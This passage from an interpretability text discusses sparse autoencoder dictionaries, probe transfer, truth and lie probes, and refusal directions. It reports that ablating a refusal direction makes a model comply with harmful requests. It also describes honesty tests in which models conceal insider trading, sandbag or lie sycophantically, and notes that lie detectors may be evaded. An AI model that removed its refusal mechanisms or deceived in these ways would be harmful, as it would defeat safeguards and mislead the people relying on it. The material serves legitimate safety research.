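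The usual measures of quality barely reflected this. The chat dictionary explained 81 per cent of the variance on chat data and 74 per cent on web text, while the web dictionary explained 75 and 81 per cent. The researchers also trained dictionaries on the base model, the version before chat training. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the version of the model. However, they trained only one dictionary for each combination and tested only this tiny model.

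One finding seems to conflict with this. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using general pre-training text. They then applied the dictionaries to chat data and to the chat versions of the models. The unexplained variance rose by only about 7 to 8 per cent in total, mostly because the text changed. They conclude that chat training mainly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones.

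The two studies agree more than they seem to. In both, a dictionary trained on general text rebuilds chat activations fairly well on average. But the dictionary Galichin and colleagues tested had no compact representation of Gemma 2 2B's refusal direction. Its best 64 features rebuilt the direction with a cosine of only 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the direction's squared length. Removing this approximation from the activations still made the model comply with harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell from 1.0 to about 0.1, as it did when the true direction was removed.

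Average reconstruction is therefore weak evidence about any particular concept. By the formula above, a concept that occurs on one token in 10,000 can be missing with almost no effect on the average.

### Different runs on the same texts

The texts don't fully determine the dictionary either, because training starts from random weights and the loss has many local minima. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They matched the features of the two dictionaries one to one, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match.

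Dictionaries of 32,768 features on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42 per cent of their features. Dictionaries of 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Seven more runs on the Pythia layer reduced the unmatched share only slowly, and about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were noise or hard to interpret, but some were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in the other dictionary was active on something unrelated. So if a single training run produces no feature for a concept, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Frequently active features tended to be shared. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

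More data helps, as the earlier results from Ghosh and colleagues showed, but it isn't enough. They prove that two dictionaries trained on different amounts of data from one source converge to the same features only if training comes close to the best possible dictionary and that dictionary is unique. Neither condition is easy to check. Identifying a known concept took much less data. The single best feature was about as accurate with 5 million tokens as with 500 million.

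Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which the unstable features cluster in subspaces that recur from run to run. If this holds generally, two runs may recover the same subspace but divide it into different features. A claim about the subspace would then be safer than a claim about a single feature.

### Rare concepts

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more hopeful account of why dictionaries differ. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few *atomic* features from a fixed but very long list. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. For a dictionary with $m$ entries, the combined frequency of everything that doesn't fit is

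$$T(m) = \sum_{j>m} p_j.$$

They prove that, under some conditions, a well-trained dictionary contains a close match for every atom with $p_i \ge C\,T(m)$, where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. A larger dictionary has a smaller $T(m)$, so it matches rarer atoms. Using different texts changes the order of the atoms, and therefore which ones meet the threshold.

The theory predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Between 26 and 59 per cent of features matched across pairs of training sets, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components. Features that were common in both sets were more likely to match. This supports the idea of a stable core of features, though many features had no match.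 It is not yet known whether the percentages are similar for the residual stream of a chat model.

Even very large dictionaries can lack features for rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them, but Anthropic's researchers found that their largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. The model clearly had the information, but individual boroughs are presumably too rare in the training text for each to get its own feature.

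More entries alone may not fix this, because training left many of them unused. About 65 per cent of the features in the 34-million dictionary were *dead*, meaning that Templeton and colleagues never saw them active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share was only 2 per cent in the 1-million dictionary. (Some dead features may just be rare. One that is active on an average of one token in 10 million has a 37 per cent chance of looking dead in such a sample.)

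### Concepts that occur together

More text from the same source can't separate two features that always occur together. Let two concepts shift activations by a length $s$ along perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, and suppose that every training text with one also has the other. The activations then only ever contain the sum

$$s\,\mathbf{a} + s\,\mathbf{b} = \sqrt{2}\,s\cdot\frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

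A single feature along $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$ reconstructs this sum as well as two separate features do, with a penalty of about $1.4\,\lambda s$ instead of $2\,\lambda s$. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg compare this to someone who only sees trees and sidewalks together and invents the word "sidewalktree" for the pair. The word becomes awkward once a tree appears alone. Similarly, if everyone who hides their anger in the training texts also says "it's fine", separating the two requires texts in which one occurs without the other.

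Small dictionaries also merge concepts that share some contexts. In one dictionary with 4,096 features, a single feature was active on transforms in mathematics, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. A dictionary with 131,072 features had separate features for them.

Larger dictionaries can create the opposite problem. In a dictionary with 512 features, one feature was active on 96 per cent of examples beginning with "ab", 88 per cent of those with "ap" and 99 per cent of those with "as". With 2,048 features, the feature for the letter "a" was active on only 24, 34 and 39 per cent of them, because more specific features were active on the rest instead. A researcher who checked only whether the feature's active examples began with "a" would not notice the gap. The general feature's coverage recovered in still larger dictionaries, and the dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries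 could use more features at once, so the researchers suspect that too strict a limit on active features caused it.

### Searching for a known concept

After training, researchers usually still need labels to find the feature for a concept they already have in mind. They run labelled prompts through the dictionary and pick the features that best separate the prompts by label. This choice depends on the prompts as much as a difference of means would.

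Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* using *answerability*, a model's ability to recognise whether it can answer a question. They searched ready-made dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2, using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer. The best single features were right about 80 per cent of the time on new SQuAD questions, compared with about 90 per cent for a linear probe on the full activation.

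*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* then tested the same features on other kinds of questions. These included questions similar to SQuAD, yes/no questions, equations in which a variable might have no value, and questions about the age of a person who was either a celebrity or unknown. Several features did well on the equations, and a few did well on the celebrity questions, where the linear probe did badly. Performance on the yes/no questions was poor. The abstract of the paper's conference version says the features' performance ranged from almost random to better than the probes.

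The most useful result came from an earlier layer, where the features chosen on SQuAD transferred worse. When the researchers searched that layer again with the other datasets, they found different features that worked well for yes/no questions, equations and celebrities. The dictionary already contained these features, but the first search, on SQuAD, had missed them. Combining several of the SQuAD features raised accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single feature.

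Heindrich and colleagues attribute the failure to transfer to the search procedure, and suspect that training splits complex concepts among several features. But the model may not represent answerability as one concept. Checking whether a passage gives a date is quite different from checking whether one has heard of a person called Tania Scott. If the model treats these separately, no single feature should transfer, and the failure would reflect how the model represents answerability. Either way, it makes sense to search with each prompt family separately and compare the resulting features.

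### Concepts on curved surfaces

A dictionary of directions is an awkward fit for a curved shape such as the circle of weekdays. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three possible outcomes for a concept whose values form a curve or curved surface:

- In *capture*, the same small group of features is active for every value, and together they span the subspace that contains the curve.
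- In *shattering*, each part of the curve has its own features, with almost no overlap.
- In *dilution*, many partly redundant features overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

Shattering would occur, for example, if the seven days of the week were equally spaced on a circle and each day had its own feature. Each activation would then need only one active feature, which is as sparse as possible. But the active features would no longer show the order of the days, because Tuesday's feature would be off on both Wednesday and Friday, even though Wednesday is closer. The order would remain only in the angles between the features' directions, whose cosines are 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart.

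Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens, and looked at concepts such as days, years, colours and temperature. Rebuilding a curve took many more features than the dimensions it occupies, which puts these dictionaries in the dilution regime. For years, most of the dictionaries had some features that were active for years with the same last digit, and others that were active for years in the same decade. Someone who found one of the last-digit features could easily take it for a detector of years ending in 7, and not see that it was part of a representation of time.

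This may also explain some of the disagreement between training runs, since there are many equally good ways to divide a circle into pieces.

A researcher can try to put the pieces back together afterwards. In real dictionaries, the angles between directions turned out to be a poor guide to which features belong together. Patterns of joint activity worked better. Bhalla and colleagues set $s_i$ to 1 when feature $i$ is active and −1 when it isn't, and fitted the model

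$$P(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i g_i s_i\Big).$$

The numbers $g_i$ account for how often each feature is active on its own. A positive $J_{ij}$ means that two features are active together more often than the rest of the model would predict, as in capture, and a negative $J_{ij}$ means that they are active together less often, as in shattering. Groups of features with strong connections of either sign recovered the known structures for temperature, colours and political bias. They also revealed a structure for measurement uncertainty in scientific text, which nobody had been looking for.

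The known structures came from templates in which only one value, such as the day, changes, so someone still had to think of the concept first. The grouping method avoids this, but the researchers call it a workaround because many features respond to several concepts, which blurs the groups.

### Labelling a feature

A dictionary's features come without names. Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active and describing what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues show representative examples from the top 20 texts for each feature. For each of four features, they also had a language model rate how well the text behind about 1,000 activations fitted the proposed description. For a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", nearly all the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones were on references to other bridges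 and monuments.

Like checking the emotion vectors' highest readings, such checks can reveal false positives but not missed cases. A feature for anger could pass with perfect scores and still fail to activate on any legal letter, even an angry one.

The label can also depend on the collection of texts. Suppose legal language and anger each add to a feature's strength. The top examples would all be legal in a collection of neutrally worded court documents, and all angry in a collection of family quarrels. Each collection would suggest a consistent label that is wrong because it leaves out the other contribution. Similarly, the "transform" feature above would probably look like an electrical feature to someone who only had engineering manuals.

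Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, described this problem before sparse autoencoders became popular. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer, and found that a seemingly consistent pattern could be illusory. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the fact that common text datasets cover only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. They advised using several datasets, and this advice applies equally to features from a dictionary.

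A newer approach gives each feature several descriptions. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 per cent of a feature's activations, sort them into five clusters by meaning, and have a language model describe each cluster. To test a description, they generate ten texts that fit it and compare the feature's activations on these and on 1,000 random texts. The score is the chance that a fitting text has a higher activation than a random one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows an earlier method that gives one description per feature.

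| Model and unit | Best of five descriptions | Average of the five | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small, dictionary features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope, dictionary features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

For neurons, the best of the five descriptions is much better than the single one, although picking the best after seeing the scores is bound to help somewhat. For dictionary features, the best one is no better than the single one, and the average description is about as good as a guess or worse. All the excerpts came from one collection of English web text, so the five descriptions can show that a feature responds to several things in that collection but can't include anything missing from it.

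### Known and unknown concepts

For a concept the researcher can already name, a dictionary is often the wrong tool. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large evaluations. In one, with 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on dictionary features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations. In the other, with 500 concepts, four simple methods detected concepts better than the dictionary did, and prompting and fine-tuning were better than the dictionary at making a model's output include a given concept. The detection result is unsurprising, because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from.

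Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that dictionaries are more useful for discovering concepts than for finding ones already known. For example, a researcher might ask which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that the researcher didn't know to test for. The paper doesn't rule out using dictionaries for known concepts, and it mentions some newer, more positive results for that use.

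Looking for missing representations of anger falls between these two kinds of task, because the researcher knows the concept but not the forms it takes. A dictionary could supply candidates, such as a feature that is active when someone politely insists that nothing is wrong. The researcher would then write contrast pairs for that situation and measure the new form directly, as in the emotion study's dialogues. The dictionary's training texts need to include the relevant contexts, and training several dictionaries on different collections of text will probably produce more candidates than training one. If no candidate turns up, the form may not exist, or it may be too rare in those texts, merged with something else or spread over many features.

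## Testing a direction on other kinds of prompts

Suppose a researcher has contrast pairs for several forms of a concept, such as anger in stories, anger in dialogues and anger behind a polite "it's fine". The researcher can compare these forms directly by fitting a direction on one and using it to detect the others. If the direction from stories detects anger in the dialogues, the model may represent anger the same way in both. If it doesn't, the two sets of texts differ in some way, but the model's representation of anger may still be the same.

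### The transfer table

Researchers use the word *transfer* for how well a direction fitted on one prompt family works on another. To measure it for every pair of families, a researcher can follow these steps:

1. For each family, collect texts with and without the concept, and divide them into a part for fitting and a part for testing.
2. Fit one direction per family, with the same method, layer and token position each time.
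3. Score the test texts of every family along every direction.
4. Put the results in a table, with a row for each family used for fitting and a column for each family used for testing.

The usual measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

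The made-up three-dimensional model from earlier is a useful first case. Each form of anger shifted its activations by 2 along an axis of its own, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$. If $\mathbf{w}$ is a fitted direction of length 1 and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the shift in the tested family, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

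where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With plenty of examples and equal numbers from each family, the difference of means gives this table:

| Fitted on | Stories | Dialogues | Hidden anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dialogues | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hidden anger | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All three families | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
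| The two families not tested | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Reading such a table starts with the diagonal, which shows how well each direction does on new texts from its own family. If a direction does badly there, its failure on other families means little. Here the diagonal is nearly perfect and every direction fails on the other families, as expected, because the three forms have nothing in common.

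More surprisingly, the direction fitted on all three families detects every form of anger quite well. It is proportional to $(1,1,1)$, the sum of the three separate directions. In the last row, a direction fitted on two families is useless on the third, so the pooled direction's success depended on having examples of every form. That success therefore doesn't show that the model has one general representation of anger. The last row is more relevant to a researcher worried about contexts that nobody has thought of.

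AUROC computed within each family also does not detect shifts in scores between families. Suppose calm stories score 0 and angry ones 2, while calm dialogues score 3 and angry ones 5. The AUROC is perfect in both families, but a monitor with its cut-off at 1 would flag every dialogue as angry. Anyone who plans to use a fixed cut-off should also report accuracy at that cut-off.

### Truth in facts and sums

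Truth is a convenient concept for this test because statements with known answers are easy to generate in many forms. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted logistic regression probes on nine kinds of statement, using the last-token activation at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models. Three kinds were simple claims about cities: that Paris is in France, that it is not in Australia, or that two such claims are both true. Three involved counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list. The other three were equations with one, two or three operations.

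When the prompt contained only the statement, a probe fitted on equations with one operation separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25. Shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain this, because the equations and the city statements have almost no words in common. A probe fitted on equations with two operations transferred only weakly. When the prompt also asked whether the statement was correct or true, and ended with "Answer:", the average rose to 1.0 for the one-operation probe and 0.96 for the two-operation probe.

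Extra words alone did not have this effect. When Poulis and colleagues replaced the question with a nonsense sentence, or with an instruction to read the statement, the probes transferred about as well as they did with no added text. When they kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the probes' directions were close to those from the bare statement. The change therefore seems to need both a question and a cue to answer it, possibly because the last token then represents the model's upcoming "yes" or "no", which would look the same for facts and sums. If so, the probe detects the answer the model is about to give, and it is debatable whether this is the same concept as the truth of a statement the model is only reading. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question and cue were almost orthogonal.

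Probes still failed to transfer to the harder tasks. A probe fitted on lists of two cities, where the model can check each city separately without counting, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe fitted on the lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations did contain a good deal of information about whether the longer statements were true, and an inability to count doesn't fully explain the failure. Performance dropped as soon as the lists had three cities. A probe fitted on equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three. None of the prompts that asked for a judgement fixed transfer to the counting tasks. The harder statements are also longer, so length could account for some of the difference.

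The results depended on the layer as well as the prompt. From layer 4 onward, probes fitted on plain statements about cities classified new plain statements almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false ones above true ones. A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would do the same, because "Paris" and "France" go together both in the true statement "Paris is in France" and in the false one "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, probes fitted on the same plain statements also worked on negated ones.

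Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, with one direction for truth in general and another that reverses when a statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues found that each direction accounted for about a third of the truth-related variance at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%, but by the middle layers the general one accounted for more. The two-dimensional account therefore seems correct for one stage of the computation, which may settle an older disagreement.

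### Truth and lying

People also say false things to please a listener or play a part, and a model can do the same. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases in a larger table for Llama 3.3 70B. Five families contained statements that are true or false by definition, as facts about the world, in logic, in fiction or in ethics. Three came from existing tests of honesty, in which a model conceals insider trading, underperforms on purpose or lies in a role. Two new families covered other kinds of lying.

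In the *sycophantic* family, the model first answers a science or mathematics question on its own. It then gets the same question from a user who claims expertise and favours a particular answer. If the model abandons its original answer for the user's, the reply counts as a lie. In the matching honest example, the user favours the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user both times, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement. (It might still succeed by detecting that the user's answer conflicts with the model's own, which isn't quite the same as detecting a lie.)

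In the *expectation-inverted* family, the researchers tell the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user expects false statements, so the researchers label the true ones as lies.

Probes fitted on any one of the five types of truth worked well on the other four. A probe fitted on definitions, for instance, had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world. These figures are slightly inflated, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and type of probe based on how well probes transferred among the same five types. Transfer to the three honesty tests was mixed, and the AUROC was only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lying.

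In the reverse test, a probe fitted on the expectation-inverted family had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth. Reversing the probe's sign would raise this to about 0.72, so it does contain information about ordinary truth. A score below 0.5 would be expected if the probe partly detects literally true statements, since these are labelled as lies in its own family. Some of the failure therefore comes from how a lie is defined, and wouldn't show that the model represents truth differently here.

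A probe fitted on all the families together did about as well on each as the best single-family probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist even where transfer between two families fails, and that the failure shows only that a single family is not enough to find them. They define a truth direction as one along which truth can be read, so a sum of separate directions, like $(1,1,1)$ in the made-up model, would qualify. They suggest that the general directions may be such sums. But a sum of known forms does not ensure that an unknown form will be detected. They advise training lie detectors on very diverse data and warn that a new kind of deception may still evade them.

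### General and specific directions in one model

Ying and colleagues removed directions in stages to test whether general and specific directions coexist. They fitted probes on all families and, using the repeated removal described earlier, found five perpendicular directions that each worked across all families. The first direction was 85 to 100 per cent accurate, depending on the family.

In the made-up model, removing $(1,1,1)$ leaves three shifts that add up to zero. Any direction that is positive for one of them must be negative for another, so a second general direction can't exist. Finding five general directions therefore counts against the simplest version of the idea that they are just sums. It doesn't rule out more complicated versions, because removing a logistic regression direction usually leaves part of the difference between the class means, as happened with gender in BERT.

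The researchers next removed directions that several families share, then fitted probes on single families. Most of these probes were accurate on their own family and close to chance on the others. An ordinary transfer table would not have revealed these family-specific directions, because ordinary probes for the same families transfer well to one another. Good transfer shows that two families have something in common, but each may also have a representation of its own.

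Some cases were intermediate. When Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one type of truth, probes for the remaining types still worked perfectly on their own families. Some still transferred well to other families, while others failed completely on particular ones. In the simplest explanation they could fit to these results, directions shared by three to six families played the largest role.

A direction that works in only one family might also represent a quirk of the dataset. For four of the five types, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the claims and made the false ones by altering true ones, which could leave traces. Steering provides some evidence against this explanation. On a separate set of 1,024 factual questions, most of the specific directions shifted Llama 3.1 8B towards correct answers, whereas the general direction shifted it towards wrong ones. However, the effects were tiny, with the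 specific directions changing the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by about 5 per cent on average. The test also favoured directions from factual datasets, and the direction for sycophancy did even worse than the general one.

### Low cosines and similar readings

Comparing the directions of two truth probes can't replace the transfer table. In the truthfulness study, a cosine near zero often did not mean that two probes detected different things. Most pairs of probes had cosines near zero, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly.

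The explanation is that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively varied in fewer than 100 dimensions, in a space of 8,192. A probe's weights in the thousands of other dimensions hardly affect its output, but they do affect the cosine. The researchers therefore used a version of the cosine that takes account of how the data vary:

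$$\cos_{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}}(\mathbf{w}_A,\mathbf{w}_B) = \frac{\mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\,\mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\,\mathbf{w}_A}\;\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\,\mathbf{w}_B}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_A$ and $\mathbf{w}_B$ are the two probes' weights, and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the tested family. Probe $A$'s score for an activation $\mathbf{h}$ is $\mathbf{w}_A\cdot\mathbf{h}$, so the covariance between the two probes' scores is $\mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\,\mathbf{w}_B$. The adjusted cosine is therefore the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the same texts.

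Take $\mathbf{w}_A = (1,3,0)$ and $\mathbf{w}_B = (1,0,3)$, and let the activations have a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in each of the others. The ordinary cosine is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.10,$$

but the adjusted one is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 9\times 0.01} \approx 0.92.$$

The probes look almost unrelated but rank texts in nearly the same order. Two probes can also look similar but rank texts very differently. For example, with weights $(3,1,0)$ and $(3,0,1)$ and variances of 0.01, 1 and 1, the ordinary cosine is 0.90 and the adjusted cosine is about 0.08.

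In the truthfulness study, a straight line based on the adjusted cosine accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer AUROC across pairs of families, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated data with five different distributions, where the true relationship was known. The adjusted cosine accounted for 95.7 to 99.9 per cent of the variation, and the ordinary cosine for 1.2 to 55.3 per cent. The simulated activations also varied mainly in a few dimensions. The two cosines would be identical if activations varied equally in all directions.

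The adjusted cosine can't replace the transfer table, because it requires a probe fitted on the tested family, and a researcher with the labels to fit that probe could measure the transfer directly. The result is more useful as a warning about studies that report only ordinary cosines. For example, the emotion vectors for the present speaker and the other speaker are nearly at right angles, but their readings could still be correlated if the two emotions tend to occur together in the tested texts.

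### One refusal direction or many

Refusal raises the same problem for steering, since quite different directions can have almost the same effect on a model. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction, the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Adding this direction to models' activations made them refuse harmless requests too.

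Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used an optimiser to search for refusal directions instead of averaging activations from prompts. They looked for a *cone*, the set of all combinations

$$\lambda_1\mathbf{b}_1 + \lambda_2\mathbf{b}_2 + \dots + \lambda_N\mathbf{b}_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

of perpendicular vectors $\mathbf{b}_i$, leaving out zero, in which every direction controls refusal. Negative coefficients are not allowed because they could reverse the effect. Cones with up to five dimensions turned up in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In higher-dimensional cones, more of the randomly chosen directions worked poorly, and within the Qwen family this deterioration was faster in smaller models.

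The optimiser selected directions for their effect on behaviour, so ordinary prompts need not differ along them. Finding a five-dimensional cone also doesn't show that the model has five separate representations. Wollschläger and colleagues found that intervening on either of two perpendicular refusal directions changed how strongly later layers expressed the other. Directions that are perpendicular at one layer are therefore not necessarily independent, because later layers can combine them. Under a stricter definition of independence, where intervening on one direction must leave the other unchanged at every layer, they still found several independent directions, though each additional one had a weaker effect.

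In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from prompts for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety, such as requests for hate speech or help with a crime. Others were unrelated to harm and involved requests that were incomplete, needed an ability the model lacks, or treated the model as a person. Another set contained harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each direction was the difference between the mean activations on 32 requests of one kind and on 32 ordinary requests.

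In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between directions from different kinds of prompts were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. Noise from the small samples can't explain this, because directions from separate samples of the same kind had average cosines of 0.95 or more. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model can't fulfil or can't understand. Topic may contribute to the differences, because most kinds were compared with the same pool of ordinary requests. The hate-speech direction, for example, could include differences between hate speech and everyday subjects that are unrelated to refusal.

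When Joad and colleagues added the directions at high strength, most of the directions made all three models refuse nearly everything, harmful or harmless. The clearest exception was the direction from incomplete requests. With that direction, Qwen refused only about half of the requests and Llama about two thirds. The similar results for the other directions are weak evidence that they are equivalent, since adding any of them at high strength may hide their differences. Results at lower strengths are more informative. The directions had similar but not identical effects at those strengths. At medium strength, Gemma refused between 91 and 99 per cent of harmful requests with every direction, but the share of harmless requests it refused ranged from 38 per cent for three of the directions to 82 per cent for the one from requests for professional advice.

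### Why different refusal directions steer alike

A common component would explain much of the similarity. Suppose every refusal direction is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to its kind:

$$\mathbf{r}_k = \sqrt{c}\;\mathbf{s} + \sqrt{1-c}\;\mathbf{t}_k,$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ and all the $\mathbf{t}_k$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between any two of these directions is then $c$, and the cosine between each of them and the shared part is $\sqrt{c}$. For cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, $\sqrt{c}$ is between 0.63 and 0.77. Adding any of the directions therefore pushes the model a long way along $\mathbf{s}$, even though the directions look rather different from one another. If $\mathbf{s}$ determines whether the model refuses, they will all have much the same effect.

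Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for a part that the 11 kinds of refusal share. For each kind, they ranked the 16,384 features of a dictionary by how much more often they were active before refusals than before ordinary replies. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features ranked in the top 1,000 for every kind. This overlap may be inflated, because few features are active at any one token. The lower parts of the lists may therefore consist of features with scores near zero, in a more or less arbitrary order. But steering with only the ten highest-ranked features for each kind also made the models refuse more often, and random features had a much weaker effect.

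The cone better explains the pairs of directions that are nearly orthogonal, which a shared part doesn't account for. Any two directions in a cone of this type have a cosine between 0 and 1, and two random ones in five dimensions have an average cosine of about 0.70. So directions with little in common could all lie in one cone, if later layers turn each of them into a refusal.

The specific parts affect how the model refuses. All of Gemma's refusals cited its own nature or limited abilities when the direction came from requests that treat the model as a person, and safety or ethics when it came from inappropriate topics. The contrast was weaker in the other two models, where the first direction most often led to refusals on safety grounds. A researcher would have needed to record the reasons for refusing, not just whether the model refused, to find several representations of refusal.

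### From implied to explicit time

A direction can also transfer well between prompts whose obvious words differ. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied how Qwen3-4B, a small open model, represents the difference between short-term and long-term options. In their data, 500 pairs of options state the time, such as "Products we can ship this quarter" and "Technologies that matter in 20 years". Another 500 pairs only imply it, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development".

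A logistic regression probe fitted on implied pairs was 99.2 per cent accurate on new implied pairs at layer 26, the best of 36 layers. Without further training, it was more than 95 per cent accurate on the pairs with explicit times. Fitting on the implied pairs was a good choice because they contain no words such as "quarter" and "years", which a probe fitted on the explicit pairs could succeed by detecting.

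This is good evidence that the probe doesn't depend on explicit time words, but weaker evidence that it detects more than vocabulary. Accuracy on the implied pairs was already about 80 per cent at the first layer, where the model has done little to combine words into a meaning, and accuracy on the explicit pairs followed it closely at every layer. Words like "troubleshooting" and "this quarter" may simply tend to occur in similar texts. Barenholtz's test with static word vectors would show how much of the transfer this explains. The two families also shared a format, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the first drafts of both, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would work on a letter a person wrote about retirement savings.

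Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted the model's preference most by steering at layers 19 to 22, and much less at layer 26, where the concept was easiest to read with a probe. The layer with the best probe results can therefore be one where the concept is hard to influence.

### Reasons for a failed transfer

A low AUROC away from the diagonal has three main explanations, and each suggests a different check:

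| Explanation | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit | Directions from two halves of the same family give different scores | Use more examples, a stronger penalty on large weights, or another layer |
| Confound in the first family | AUROC well below 0.5 on a family where the confound is reversed | Rebalance the first family and fit again |
| Different representation | Both families' own probes work well, and the failure survives the other checks | Compute a direction for each family and test what each one does |

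Poor fit is the easiest to check, and it can affect even a study's main comparison. Ying and colleagues report that probes for other types of truth detected sycophantic lying better in base models than in chat models. For Llama, the AUROC was 0.74 before chat training and about 0.6 afterwards, which suggests that the training moved the model's representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood. But in two Qwen models, a similar separation appeared only when the researchers used a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights. Because a conclusion about the model can depend on the probe's settings, it makes sense to report results for several settings.

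A direction can also work less well on new texts because they are longer. Many probes score the average activation over a reply. If a lie takes up 20 tokens of a 2,000-token reply, it gets only 1 per cent of the weight in that average, even if the model represents it just as it would in a short reply. Scoring short stretches of text and keeping the highest score avoids this dilution, but gives long texts more chances to produce a false alarm. The reversal of the "factuality" direction that Lampinen and colleagues saw during a long conversation is a different problem. The order of true and false answers along the direction changed, and no way of combining token scores would restore it.

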